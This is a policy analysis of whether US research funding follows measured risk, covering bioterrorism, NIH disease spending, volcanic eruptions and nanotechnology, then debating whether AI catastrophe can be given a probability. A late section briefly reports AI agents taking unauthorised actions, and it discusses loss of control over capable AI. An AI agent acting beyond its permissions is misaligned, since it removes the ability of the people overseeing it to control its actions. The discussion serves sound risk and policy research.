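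Because an enemy can adapt, the historical rate of attacks is a poor guide to the risk, but that does not show that the risk is high. Officials also needed evidence about what potential attackers wanted and were able to do. A commission created by Congress interviewed more than 250 officials and experts and concluded in December 2008 that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years, most likely a biological one. It also accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' abilities with such weapons were "rudimentary". No mass-casualty biological attack occurred in those five years. This does not prove that the commission's judgement was unreasonable, because a probable event can easily fail to happen, but the judgement was based on little data.

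### Could another hazard follow the same path?

Bioterrorism shows that a hazard can win research money without a frequency record. It also suggests that officials don't need a numerical risk estimate, because the government's first formal risk assessment came after the budget had grown. But the anthrax letters gave bioterrorism political advantages that other hazards may lack.

Two of the recovered letters were addressed to Senators Thomas Daschle and Patrick Leahy, so people who controlled the budget were among the targets. Asteroids, by contrast, had never killed a constituent, as George Brown admitted. The letters also came just after the worst terrorist attack in US history, when al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect and the public wanted protection. The defence and health departments already had laboratories, contractors and staff who could spend new money quickly.

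The enemy seems to have mattered more for starting the programme than for keeping it going. The FBI's 2008 announcement about Ivins moved suspicion from foreign terrorists to an American insider. But civilian biodefense funding, excluding BioShield, was $5.5 billion that year, $6.0 billion in 2009 and $5.7 billion in 2010, according to Sell and Watson. By then hospitals, universities and state health departments were all receiving some of the money, and much of their work was useful even without an attack.

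The budget for fiscal 2001 may be a better guide for a hazard that has not yet struck. The government was already spending about $580 million on research against biological weapons, although they had never killed an American in a terrorist attack. More than three-quarters of this came from the Defense Department, which had a long-standing duty to protect soldiers from weapons that other states had built. The NIH, which had no such duty, spent $53 million. An AI catastrophe is closer to bioterrorism before the anthrax letters than after them. Funding for research on it may depend heavily on whether an agency with money already regards the problem as its own.

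## Across other hazards, does research money follow measured risk?

Asteroids, pandemics and bioterrorism are a very small sample, and each has its own history. Common diseases provide a larger sample. Health agencies count the illnesses and deaths from these diseases every year, and the NIH publishes its spending on each. If research money follows good data in any field, it should do so in medicine.

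### Disease burden and the NIH budget

Researchers often measure the harm a disease does in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to disability or early death. In a 1999 study of 29 conditions, Gross, Anderson and Powe found that DALYs accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in what the NIH spent on them in 1996. Deaths predicted funding only weakly, and the number of people with a disease did not predict it at all.

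Congress was already worried about how the NIH divided its money and asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review it. In 1998 the institute recommended paying more attention to disease burden. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis with 2006 spending to check whether the NIH had done so. They found that burden accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in funding, slightly less than before. A condition with twice the burden of another received 37 per cent more money on average, so one with ten times the burden received a little under three times as much.

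The table gives some of their figures. The last column divides each condition's funding by its burden.

| Condition | NIH research funding, 2006 | Healthy years lost in North America, 2004 | Funding per year lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | $150 million | 10,000 | $15,000 |
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 583,000 | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | 684,000 | $1,050 |
| Diabetes | $1,038 million | 1,473,000 | $705 |
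| Ischaemic heart disease | $398 million | 3,048,000 | $131 |
| Injuries | $355 million | 4,484,000 | $79 |
| Depression | $335 million | 4,564,000 | $73 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | 1,647,000 | $41 |

AIDS research received about $2.5 billion more than the disease's burden predicted. Depression research received $719 million less than predicted, and the shortfalls for injuries and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were nearly as large. COPD killed 132,000 people a year in North America, while AIDS killed 14,000.

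AIDS and tuberculosis do most of their damage in poorer countries, so burden in North America may be the wrong comparison. Gillum and colleagues tried worldwide burden and projected future burden instead, but neither predicted funding any better. The only other factor that improved their prediction was the income of charities devoted to each disease. Together, burden and charity income accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in funding. Rich charities may lobby for research money, or their income may reflect how much the public already cares about a disease.

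### Money tends to stay where it is

Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008*, followed 46 diseases from 2008 to 2019, because a comparison in a single year cannot show whether funding responds to new information. Burden in 2019 accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 accounted for 88 per cent. Once they accounted for 2008 funding, the additional variation explained by burden was not statistically significant.

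Changes in disease burden and changes in funding were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. Drug use disorders' share of the total US burden grew by more than half, from 3.5 to 5.5 per cent, while their funding rose by a quarter after inflation. Lung cancer's share fell slightly, but its funding nearly doubled. Alzheimer's disease and other dementias received the largest increase, from $530 million to $2.4 billion, although their share of the burden hardly changed.

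Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, call the Alzheimer's increase a deliberate political act. They report that some researchers responded by adding references to the disease to grant applications that had little to do with it. They studied 27 conditions but left HIV/AIDS out of the main results because it distorted them so much. For the other 26, no measure of burden accounted for more than about 5 per cent of the variation in 2019 funding. The earlier studies' figures are far higher, but much of the gap may come from the method. Carter and Gevorkian compared percentage shares directly, whereas the earlier studies used logarithms, which stop a few very large values from dominating the result.

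The NIH has long explained such findings by saying that it follows scientific opportunity, while its critics have said that it follows politics (Johnson, 1998, *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting*). Following opportunity is reasonable, since money spent on a disease that nobody knows how to attack may achieve little. Research on one disease can also help with others. Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV drugs led to similar treatments for hepatitis C. But Ballreich and colleagues doubted that the best opportunities had stayed with the same diseases for over a decade. They thought a more important reason might be that people at the NIH and in medical schools have built careers on particular diseases and may argue for keeping the money there.

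Older institutes within the NIH also have bigger budgets. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found a correlation of 0.636 between an institute's age in 1998 and the logarithm of its budget, so age accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. Disease burden accounted for roughly the same share in the 1999 study, though that study compared diseases rather than institutes. An older institute has had more time to grow and to gather staff and grant-holders who would fight a cut.

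These results weaken the legibility thesis less than they seem to. Burden still predicts a disease's funding better than deaths or newspaper coverage does, and the 2008 budgets that predict the 2019 ones so well may have reflected earlier burden. Carter and Gevorkian found their strongest correlations in the oldest data and suggest that the original allocations may have matched burden more closely. If so, funders use measured burden to help set a disease's initial budget but don't update the amount afterwards.

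The thesis does fail when tested against changes over time. A disease whose burden rose was hardly more likely to gain money than one whose burden fell, even though the data on disease burden are much better than any data on pandemics and officials can look them up every year. Congress also repeated in a 2006 law that it wanted the NIH to address public health needs.

### Large volcanic eruptions have a rate but little money

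Rare natural disasters, unlike diseases, have no patients to lobby for research. Large volcanic eruptions are one example, even though scientists can estimate their frequency. These eruptions leave sulphur in polar ice, so researchers can count the sulphur spikes in ice cores much as astronomers count craters. The National's *Volcanoes are the next big threat humanity is unprepared for* (2022) reported one such analysis, which found that magnitude 7 eruptions happen about once every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought. Eruptions of this size are ten to a hundred times larger than the one in Tonga in 2022. Supereruptions, the next step up, happen roughly every 15,000 years.

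In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, a comment in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani (2022) compared this hazard with asteroids and argued that governments were neglecting it. An asteroid more than 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so magnitude 7 eruptions are about 800 times as common. At the older rate of one every 1,250 years, they would still be 400 times as common.

Nobody knows how many people such an eruption would kill today, but we can calculate how many it would have to kill to match the risk from asteroids. NASA's 2017 team put the remaining asteroid risk at about 180 casualties a year. With one eruption every 625 years, each would have to kill an average of 112,500 people to equal that, or about one person in 70,000 worldwide. To match the 3,000 deaths a year that Morrison and colleagues estimated before the large asteroid surveys, each would have to kill about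 1.9 million. Mani told Air Quality News that eruptions of this size had caused abrupt climate change and the collapse of civilisations in the distant past. If an eruption ruined harvests in several countries at once, either death toll would be plausible.

The money is distributed very differently. NASA spent $296.7 million on planetary defense in 2024. The University of Cambridge, where Mani works, described a large eruption as "close to ignored" in its announcement of the *Nature* comment. That is the judgement of two researchers who want more attention for their own subject, and it refers to preparation for a worldwide disaster. Governments do pay to monitor dangerous volcanoes to protect people nearby, and a fair comparison of the two budgets would require deciding how much of that monitoring to count.

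Perhaps asteroids get more money because people can do more about them. *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, in Eos, mentions DART, NASA's $300 million deflection test, and engineers can't do anything similar to a volcano. Cassidy and Mani reply that deflecting an asteroid also seemed inconceivable until recently, and that geothermal drilling has reached magma without much damage. But reaching magma doesn't show that people could prevent an eruption. Their case for preparation is stronger, because a country can store food and protect its supply chains without controlling a volcano.

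An agency's interests may explain the gap better. Finding an asteroid takes a telescope and deflecting one takes a spacecraft, and space agencies already like to build both. It is harder to name an agency that would gain from preparing for failed harvests around the world. Ice already held evidence of large eruptions, but Cassidy told Eos that he became interested in them when COVID-19 made him wonder how well countries had prepared for other rare disasters.

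### Nanotechnology won safety money without a rate

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where familiar substances can behave differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), President Clinton launched a federal research programme in 2000. Its budget grew from $464 million in fiscal 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2010. Some of that money went to research on whether the new materials were dangerous.

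In April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology. The briefing paper, printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), contains no estimate of risk. It begins with a magazine article by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared that tiny self-replicating robots could endanger humanity, and with Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, which brought the same fear to a wider public. The paper says that many experts dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction. It then describes a more ordinary worry, that very small particles might enter the body and prove toxic, and says that scientists had completed few comprehensive studies.

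The paper also quotes a review by the National Academy of Sciences. The reviewers thought that the makers of nuclear power and genetically modified food had suffered for ignoring public concerns, while molecular biologists had done better by addressing them early. This argument is about protecting a new technology from its critics, so it applies whether the danger is large or small.

The safety provision was part of a bill that many people supported for other reasons. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, introduced it with Mike Honda, a Democrat from California, and Ron Wyden sponsored a Senate version. Datamation's *Nanotechnology Congress thinks big about small tech* lists the National Association of Manufacturers and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the legislation's supporters. The House bill set up a research programme on societal and ethical concerns and required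 agencies to make it part of their other nanotechnology research as far as possible. The House passed the legislation 405 to 19, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

Later reviewers of nanotechnology used the lack of a risk estimate as a reason for research. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011) describes official reviews from 2006 and 2008 that both concluded nobody could yet rigorously assess the risk. Laboratory results conflicted. In one experiment carbon nanotubes damaged the lungs of mice, but other scientists suspected that contaminants had caused the damage. A German institute found no toxicity in three of its four tests and traced the fourth result to a flaw in the test. The nanotechnology reviewers lacked the data even for the kind of calculation used in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which engineers estimated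 the probability of a nuclear reactor accident from the failures of components.

The president's science advisers gave a commercial reason as well. They warned that uncertainty about the risks could undermine trust among "investors, businesses, and consumers", and said that some industries were already avoiding nanotechnology for fear of a public backlash. A government that has put billions of dollars into a technology may think it worth spending a few million more on safety research to reassure customers and protect its investment, even if it thinks the technology is probably harmless.

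The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives recent figures under a category called "responsible development". The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* (2023) shows that this category includes the safety research.

| Fiscal year | All federal nanotechnology research | Responsible development | Share |
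|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $2,248.3 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122.4 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (White House request) | $1,449.1 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

In 2024, the government spent more on nanotechnology safety, for which it had no accident rate, than the $41 million NASA spent on planetary defense, excluding its new space telescope. That counts strongly against the claim that a hazard needs a frequency record to win research money.

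Yet the money did not go to the hazard that had caused the most alarm. A 2011 government research strategy listed five needs: measuring nanomaterials, human exposure to them, their effects on human health, their effects on the environment, and assessing and managing their risks. None of the five concerns Joy's self-replicating robots. Scientists could expose mice to nanoparticles and observe the effects, but they could not run a comparable experiment on a machine that did not exist. That may be why the strategy left the robots out, though experts' doubts about Joy's scenario may explain the omission just as well. Still, a defender of a weaker legibility thesis could argue that researchers need something they can measure, even if it is not a rate.

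### Does a host programme protect safety research?

Nanotechnology safety research had the support of a much larger programme that stood to benefit from it. Work on other hazards has also drawn support from larger programmes. The search for asteroids grew when NASA wanted somewhere to send astronauts, and much of the biodefense budget also paid for hospitals and general research on infection. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy that he thought preparations for a global catastrophe would be easier to pass if they also helped with hurricanes and droughts.

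But placing a small field within a larger research programme does not guarantee it funding. In fiscal 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US basic research, invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology. It received few and funded none. According to the academy review that the House committee quoted, social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers, and the review committees included no social scientists. Applicants could also choose from six optional extras, such as international collaboration, and most chose something more familiar. The foundation later required proposals for new fabrication centres to cover societal implications.

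The 2026 request would cut nanotechnology research as a whole by 32 per cent from the 2025 level, and responsible development by 68 per cent. The Department of Energy, one of the largest funders of nanotechnology, put nothing into responsible development in any of the three years. Agencies seem to treat this research as expendable when money is short.

One remedy is to reserve a fixed percentage of a technology's research budget for studying its risks. In testimony to Congress, Maynard (2008) asked for at least 10 per cent of federal nanotechnology research money to go to environmental, health and safety research. In 2024 that would have been about $225 million, four times what the government spent on responsible development. A fixed percentage is easier to agree on politically because it doesn't require agreement on the probability of harm, and the safety budget grows with the technology's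 funding. But the percentage is arbitrary. Ten per cent may be far too much or far too little, depending on how dangerous the technology is, and the rule provides no way to determine that.

Regulators provide a different kind of support, because they have to make decisions about products whether or not the science is ready. The Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines, has spent more on nanotechnology as more products that use it arrive for approval. The Environmental Protection Agency spends all its nanotechnology money on responsible development. Under the 2026 request, the two agencies' combined spending on responsible development would fall only from $4.5 million to $4.1 million, or 9 per cent, while everyone else's would fall by about three-quarters. These sums are small, and Congress does not have to follow the request. The regulators' figures also exclude the National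 Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers but does not write the rules, and which would lose all of its $8 million. Even so, the contrast suggests that research is more likely to last when an agency needs the results to do its job.

### The hazards that left no documents

Features that funded hazards have in common may not explain why they were funded, because unfunded hazards may share them. Suppose nine in ten funded hazards had a host programme. That would be evidence that a host programme helps win money if only one in ten unfunded hazards had one, but not if nine in ten did. Nobody has the list of unfunded hazards needed for this comparison. Programmes that win money produce hearings, budget tables and official reviews, while failed proposals may leave only a rejected application.

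This problem is smaller in the NIH studies because they include diseases with very little funding, but it remains. The agency reports its spending in 285 research areas and diseases, and Ballreich and colleagues could match spending to burden for 46 diseases. A disease that has never attracted enough research to get its own category cannot appear in the comparison. If such diseases do much harm, the link between burden and funding is weaker than the published figures indicate.

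Risk estimates also have a selection problem. In Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), the researcher Carl Shulman observes that people who believe a risk is large are more likely to write about it. A hazard that worries a few specialists may therefore have an alarming published estimate but no budget, while one that worries nobody has neither. At the time, organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general had combined budgets of only a few million dollars a year. Large eruptions are a rare example of a neglected hazard that is well documented, because two researchers objected to the neglect in a prominent journal.

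## Can a defensible probability be put on an AI catastrophe?

Scientists can estimate how often very large volcanoes erupt, even if governments do little with the estimates. People disagree about whether anyone can give a useful probability for an AI catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are highly misleading as a guide for governments.

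They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and accept that private companies may find them helpful. But they think governments must justify burdensome decisions to the people who bear the burden. If a government stops a company from releasing its AI models openly, the company can reasonably ask where the probability behind that decision came from.

### The case against using a number

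A forecaster might estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from similar events in the past. Even car insurers have to choose which drivers count as similar to a customer, and the choice might change their estimate by 20 per cent, which is close enough for their purposes. For AI, people have suggested reference classes including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build an AI system far more capable than people, or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

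A forecaster without past cases might deduce the probability from a theory of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often larger ones happen from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it must match the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than anything in asteroid modelling, and it does not address loss of control.

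Even for asteroids, the best-measured hazard, estimating the chance of extinction takes a good deal of judgement. The impact rate comes from counts and physics, but Morrison and colleagues thought their threshold for a global catastrophe could be ten times too high or too low. The pseudonymous blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

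Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have only judgement to go on for AI, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". A mathematical model would not remove the problem, because forecasters would still have to allow for the model being wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a billion, but forecasters guess that it has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from those two guesses.

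### The forecasting tournament

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other hazards.

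*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, reports that participants first answered alone and then joined online groups of their own type. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded people for accurate predictions and for writing arguments that improved other people's predictions. Prizes for the long-range questions could not wait until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on those questions.

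Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

With a world population of 8 billion and 78 years to go until 2100, the experts' median probability implies about 3 million expected deaths a year, and the superforecasters' about 390,000. The lower figure is still more than 2,000 times the 180 casualties a year that NASA's team estimated for asteroids in 2017. An official who accepted either median would have to rank AI far above asteroids, so the eightfold gap between the groups matters less for that decision than whether either number deserves any trust.

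Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to combine their strengths and converge on good predictions, but in most risk categories they did not. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

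The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes three views of AI that could produce such a split. Some people think the technology is overhyped, others that it is powerful but manageable, and others that it may lead to autonomous systems far more powerful than humans. Someone with the last view will probably give a much higher probability of extinction than someone with the first, even if both have read the same research.

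By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
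|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that if governments use any of these estimates, they should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have done better than subject specialists in past research. These results weaken that advice for AI, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Predicting test scores is a different task from judging whether people would keep control of a very capable system.

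### The wording of the question

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to express the risk as "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. By the same arithmetic, the first answer implies about 2 million expected deaths a year and the second between three and four.

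titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down. Asking for a percentage may also have pushed them up, because people rarely use percentages below 1 in everyday life. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a very large factor, and nothing in the survey shows which.

People may also have given high answers to the first question because they were trying to be modest about what they know. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to give the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He feels that being 99 per cent sure it won't happen would be overconfident, so he answers 5 per cent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If people routinely answer this way, the hazards they understand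 least will seem the most likely.

Specialists may be less easily swayed, but their answers can vary just as widely. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Officials can also misread the numbers they receive. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called her view optimistic because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise figures, which policymakers then interpret only as a vague sense of fear.

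### Can anyone check a forecaster's skill?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections is much evidence of skill at predicting extinction, so a good track record may not support an estimate that the forecaster cannot explain. They also show that the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize errors about rare events.

They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other also reports it, but never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. To be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

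Far fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because luck then affects them equally. About 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only questions with a true probability below 1 per cent distinguish the two forecasters, so a test using only those would need about 1,000. A large tournament on rare events could therefore identify people who habitually overestimate the probability of such events. It would have to use events that sometimes happen, such as floods or bank failures, and a forecaster who did well on those might still be wrong about AI.

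Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors in AI forecasts overstate the risk. AI researchers often choose the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons people might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions on AI. But some biases do lead people to underestimate risk, such as one titotal mentions called normalcy bias, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present, which leads people to ignore the threat of natural disasters.

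### Deciding without probabilities

Officials who refuse to use probabilities still have to decide what to do, and their decisions will reflect some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied under their essay that this is also a confident claim about an uncertain future.

Supporters of forecasting make a similar complaint about words such as "negligible". One person may use "negligible" for a chance of one in a million and another for one in a hundred, and they may never notice that they disagree. Giving numbers would show how far apart they are and let others see how each person responds to new evidence, though it would not improve either guess.

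Numerical forecasts have sometimes been more informative than verbal ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February 2022. The invasion came 13 days later. But wars have many precedents, and this question was resolved within months, so it was a much easier test of forecasting than human extinction caused by AI.

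Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with policies that restrict people's freedom, and they accept that forecasts for lower-stakes policies need less justification. A research grant costs taxpayers money but does not stop anyone from building or releasing a model. By their reasoning, a rough probability could justify a modest research budget but would fall far short of justifying a ban. But they fear that governments would feel bound to multiply their spending many times over if they took even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe at face value.

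### The problem of a baseline

Another reader of the essay raised a difficulty that better data would not remove. Astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody did anything about them. That rate is the right starting point for policy, even if people would probably deflect a dangerous asteroid, because the low risk after deflection is no reason to give up on deflection. Climate scientists can also describe, at least roughly, what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions.

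AI has no such starting point, because without human activity there would be no AI. Forecasters could try to imagine AI becoming more capable while nobody works on safety, but companies already try to make their products controllable and reliable because customers want that. It is therefore unclear which efforts a forecaster should leave out.

A forecast of AI catastrophe can mislead officials who set research budgets, because the forecaster may have already assumed that the research will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, expecting governments to fund plenty of safety research, but would say 5 per cent if they did not. An official who sees only the 3 per cent cannot tell how much the research reduces the risk. If the official then cuts the budget because 3 per cent seems low, the risk rises to 5 per cent by the forecaster's own estimate.

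Probabilities can help a government compare two policies on AI risk. It needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe under each, and neither estimate has to assume that nobody intervenes. Forecasters could supply both, though they would also have to guess how well the research would work. Analysts of bioterrorism faced a similar difficulty when they tried to allow for attackers who respond to defences.

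### Will the estimates converge?

Early asteroid estimates also varied widely. At Snowmass in 1981, the highest yearly risk that participants thought conceivable was more than 3,000 times the lowest. In the forecasting tournament, the AI experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because quartiles leave out the most extreme answers. But they suggest that wide disagreement among early estimates does not make a hazard impossible to estimate.

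When a telescope survey finds fewer asteroids than expected, everyone has to lower their estimate of the impact rate. The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific approaches converge on it as data come in, and argues that asteroid risk has such a probability but AI risk does not.

The argument relies on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. The rule multiplies the odds of one theory against another by how much more likely the new evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose one person thinks that people will almost certainly lose control of AI once it is much more capable than they are, and another thinks that they almost certainly won't. Both expect no catastrophe before that point. Another year without one is therefore equally likely under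 both theories, so it multiplies the odds by one and does nothing to settle the disagreement.

Events can even push the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates further apart. The essay gives the example of an AI system that discovers many unknown security flaws in software. A pessimist may raise their estimate because they conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control of it. An optimist may lower theirs because they see an early warning that will make governments act in time.

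The essay overstates its case in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave such beliefs unchanged. That is true only of theories that predict the same thing for the whole period. Someone who believes in a constant 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year expects only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one for 20 years, and should lose confidence in that belief as years pass without one. Researchers can also test parts of a theory, for example by checking whether AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Such tests might bring the estimates closer together. But asteroid researchers knew in advance that counting more asteroids would improve their estimates, while AI researchers have no equivalent measurement that they can expect everyone to accept.

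### How RAND treated AI

The 2022 law behind RAND's assessment, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires a report on global catastrophic risk every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It must also estimate the likelihood of each of the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". The law names asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but covers AI only under "emerging technologies".

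Willis and colleagues described the likelihood of each hazard and the evidence for it in very different terms.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 300 m across: once in 100,000 years; about 3 km: once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear, but the geological record is incomplete |
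| Pandemics | No single rate; human behaviour is raising the likelihood | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues briefly defended their decision not to make probabilities central. Evidence was sparse for many of the hazards, and AI was entirely new. They thought that even structured methods of questioning experts would probably fall short for such a risk, and they expected to have low confidence in any probability for the foreseeable future. Beard and colleagues, by contrast, wanted researchers to use those methods more. Willis and colleagues also argued that the six hazards came from such different processes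 that ranking them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed.

Willis and colleagues instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it would unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. This lets analysts identify which steps in a disaster they understand. The approach worked less well for AI. Planners can stockpile food for a nuclear war, or prepare evacuations for an eruption or an asteroid impact. For AI, Willis and colleagues wrote only that the response and recovery category did not apply, because the possible paths and outcomes were too uncertain.

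They warned readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability. They also recommended a larger, coordinated programme of federally funded research to reduce uncertainty about all such risks and improve ways of managing them. A team working for the government therefore recommended research on AI risk without first giving a probability for it.

Other analysts have been more willing to compare AI with other hazards. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* describes a study of solar storms, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics and AI, which concluded that AI most likely posed the greatest risk to humanity. However, the study describes the literature on such catastrophes as speculative, because none of them has yet happened. Anyone who ranks AI first has to believe that it poses a greater risk than hazards for which there is much better evidence.

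### Do AI incidents begin a frequency record?

Smaller AI failures have already happened, and people can count them. Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, and in 2026 developers disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, took unauthorised actions.

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, analysts would need to know how many agents were running, for how long and with what permissions. If the number of incidents doubles while the use of agents grows fourfold, agents have become safer on average, although the total harm may have increased. The systems also change quickly, and developers add safeguards after a failure, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's. Marani and colleagues had a similar problem with pandemics, but the conditions they studied changed more slowly, over decades.

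Some incidents will also be missing. Researchers could estimate how many by comparing two independent databases, much as astronomers use repeat sightings of asteroids. If half the incidents in one database also appeared in the other, that would suggest the second had recorded about half of the total. But this method can't account for incidents that companies never notice or keep to themselves, because it works only if every incident has some chance of entering both databases.

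Even an imperfect record of small failures could be useful to an insurer, because many policies last only a year and the insurer can raise prices if claims are higher than expected. The harder problem is that thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model. Car accidents mostly happen independently, but a single flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from all its users at once. A record of isolated failures would give little warning of such a loss, and no insurance market could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

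Going from small incidents to a global catastrophe requires a much longer extrapolation. titotal shows how unreliable this can be even with a much better record, a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the number of deaths rises. If this pattern held up to the whole human population, the chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion.

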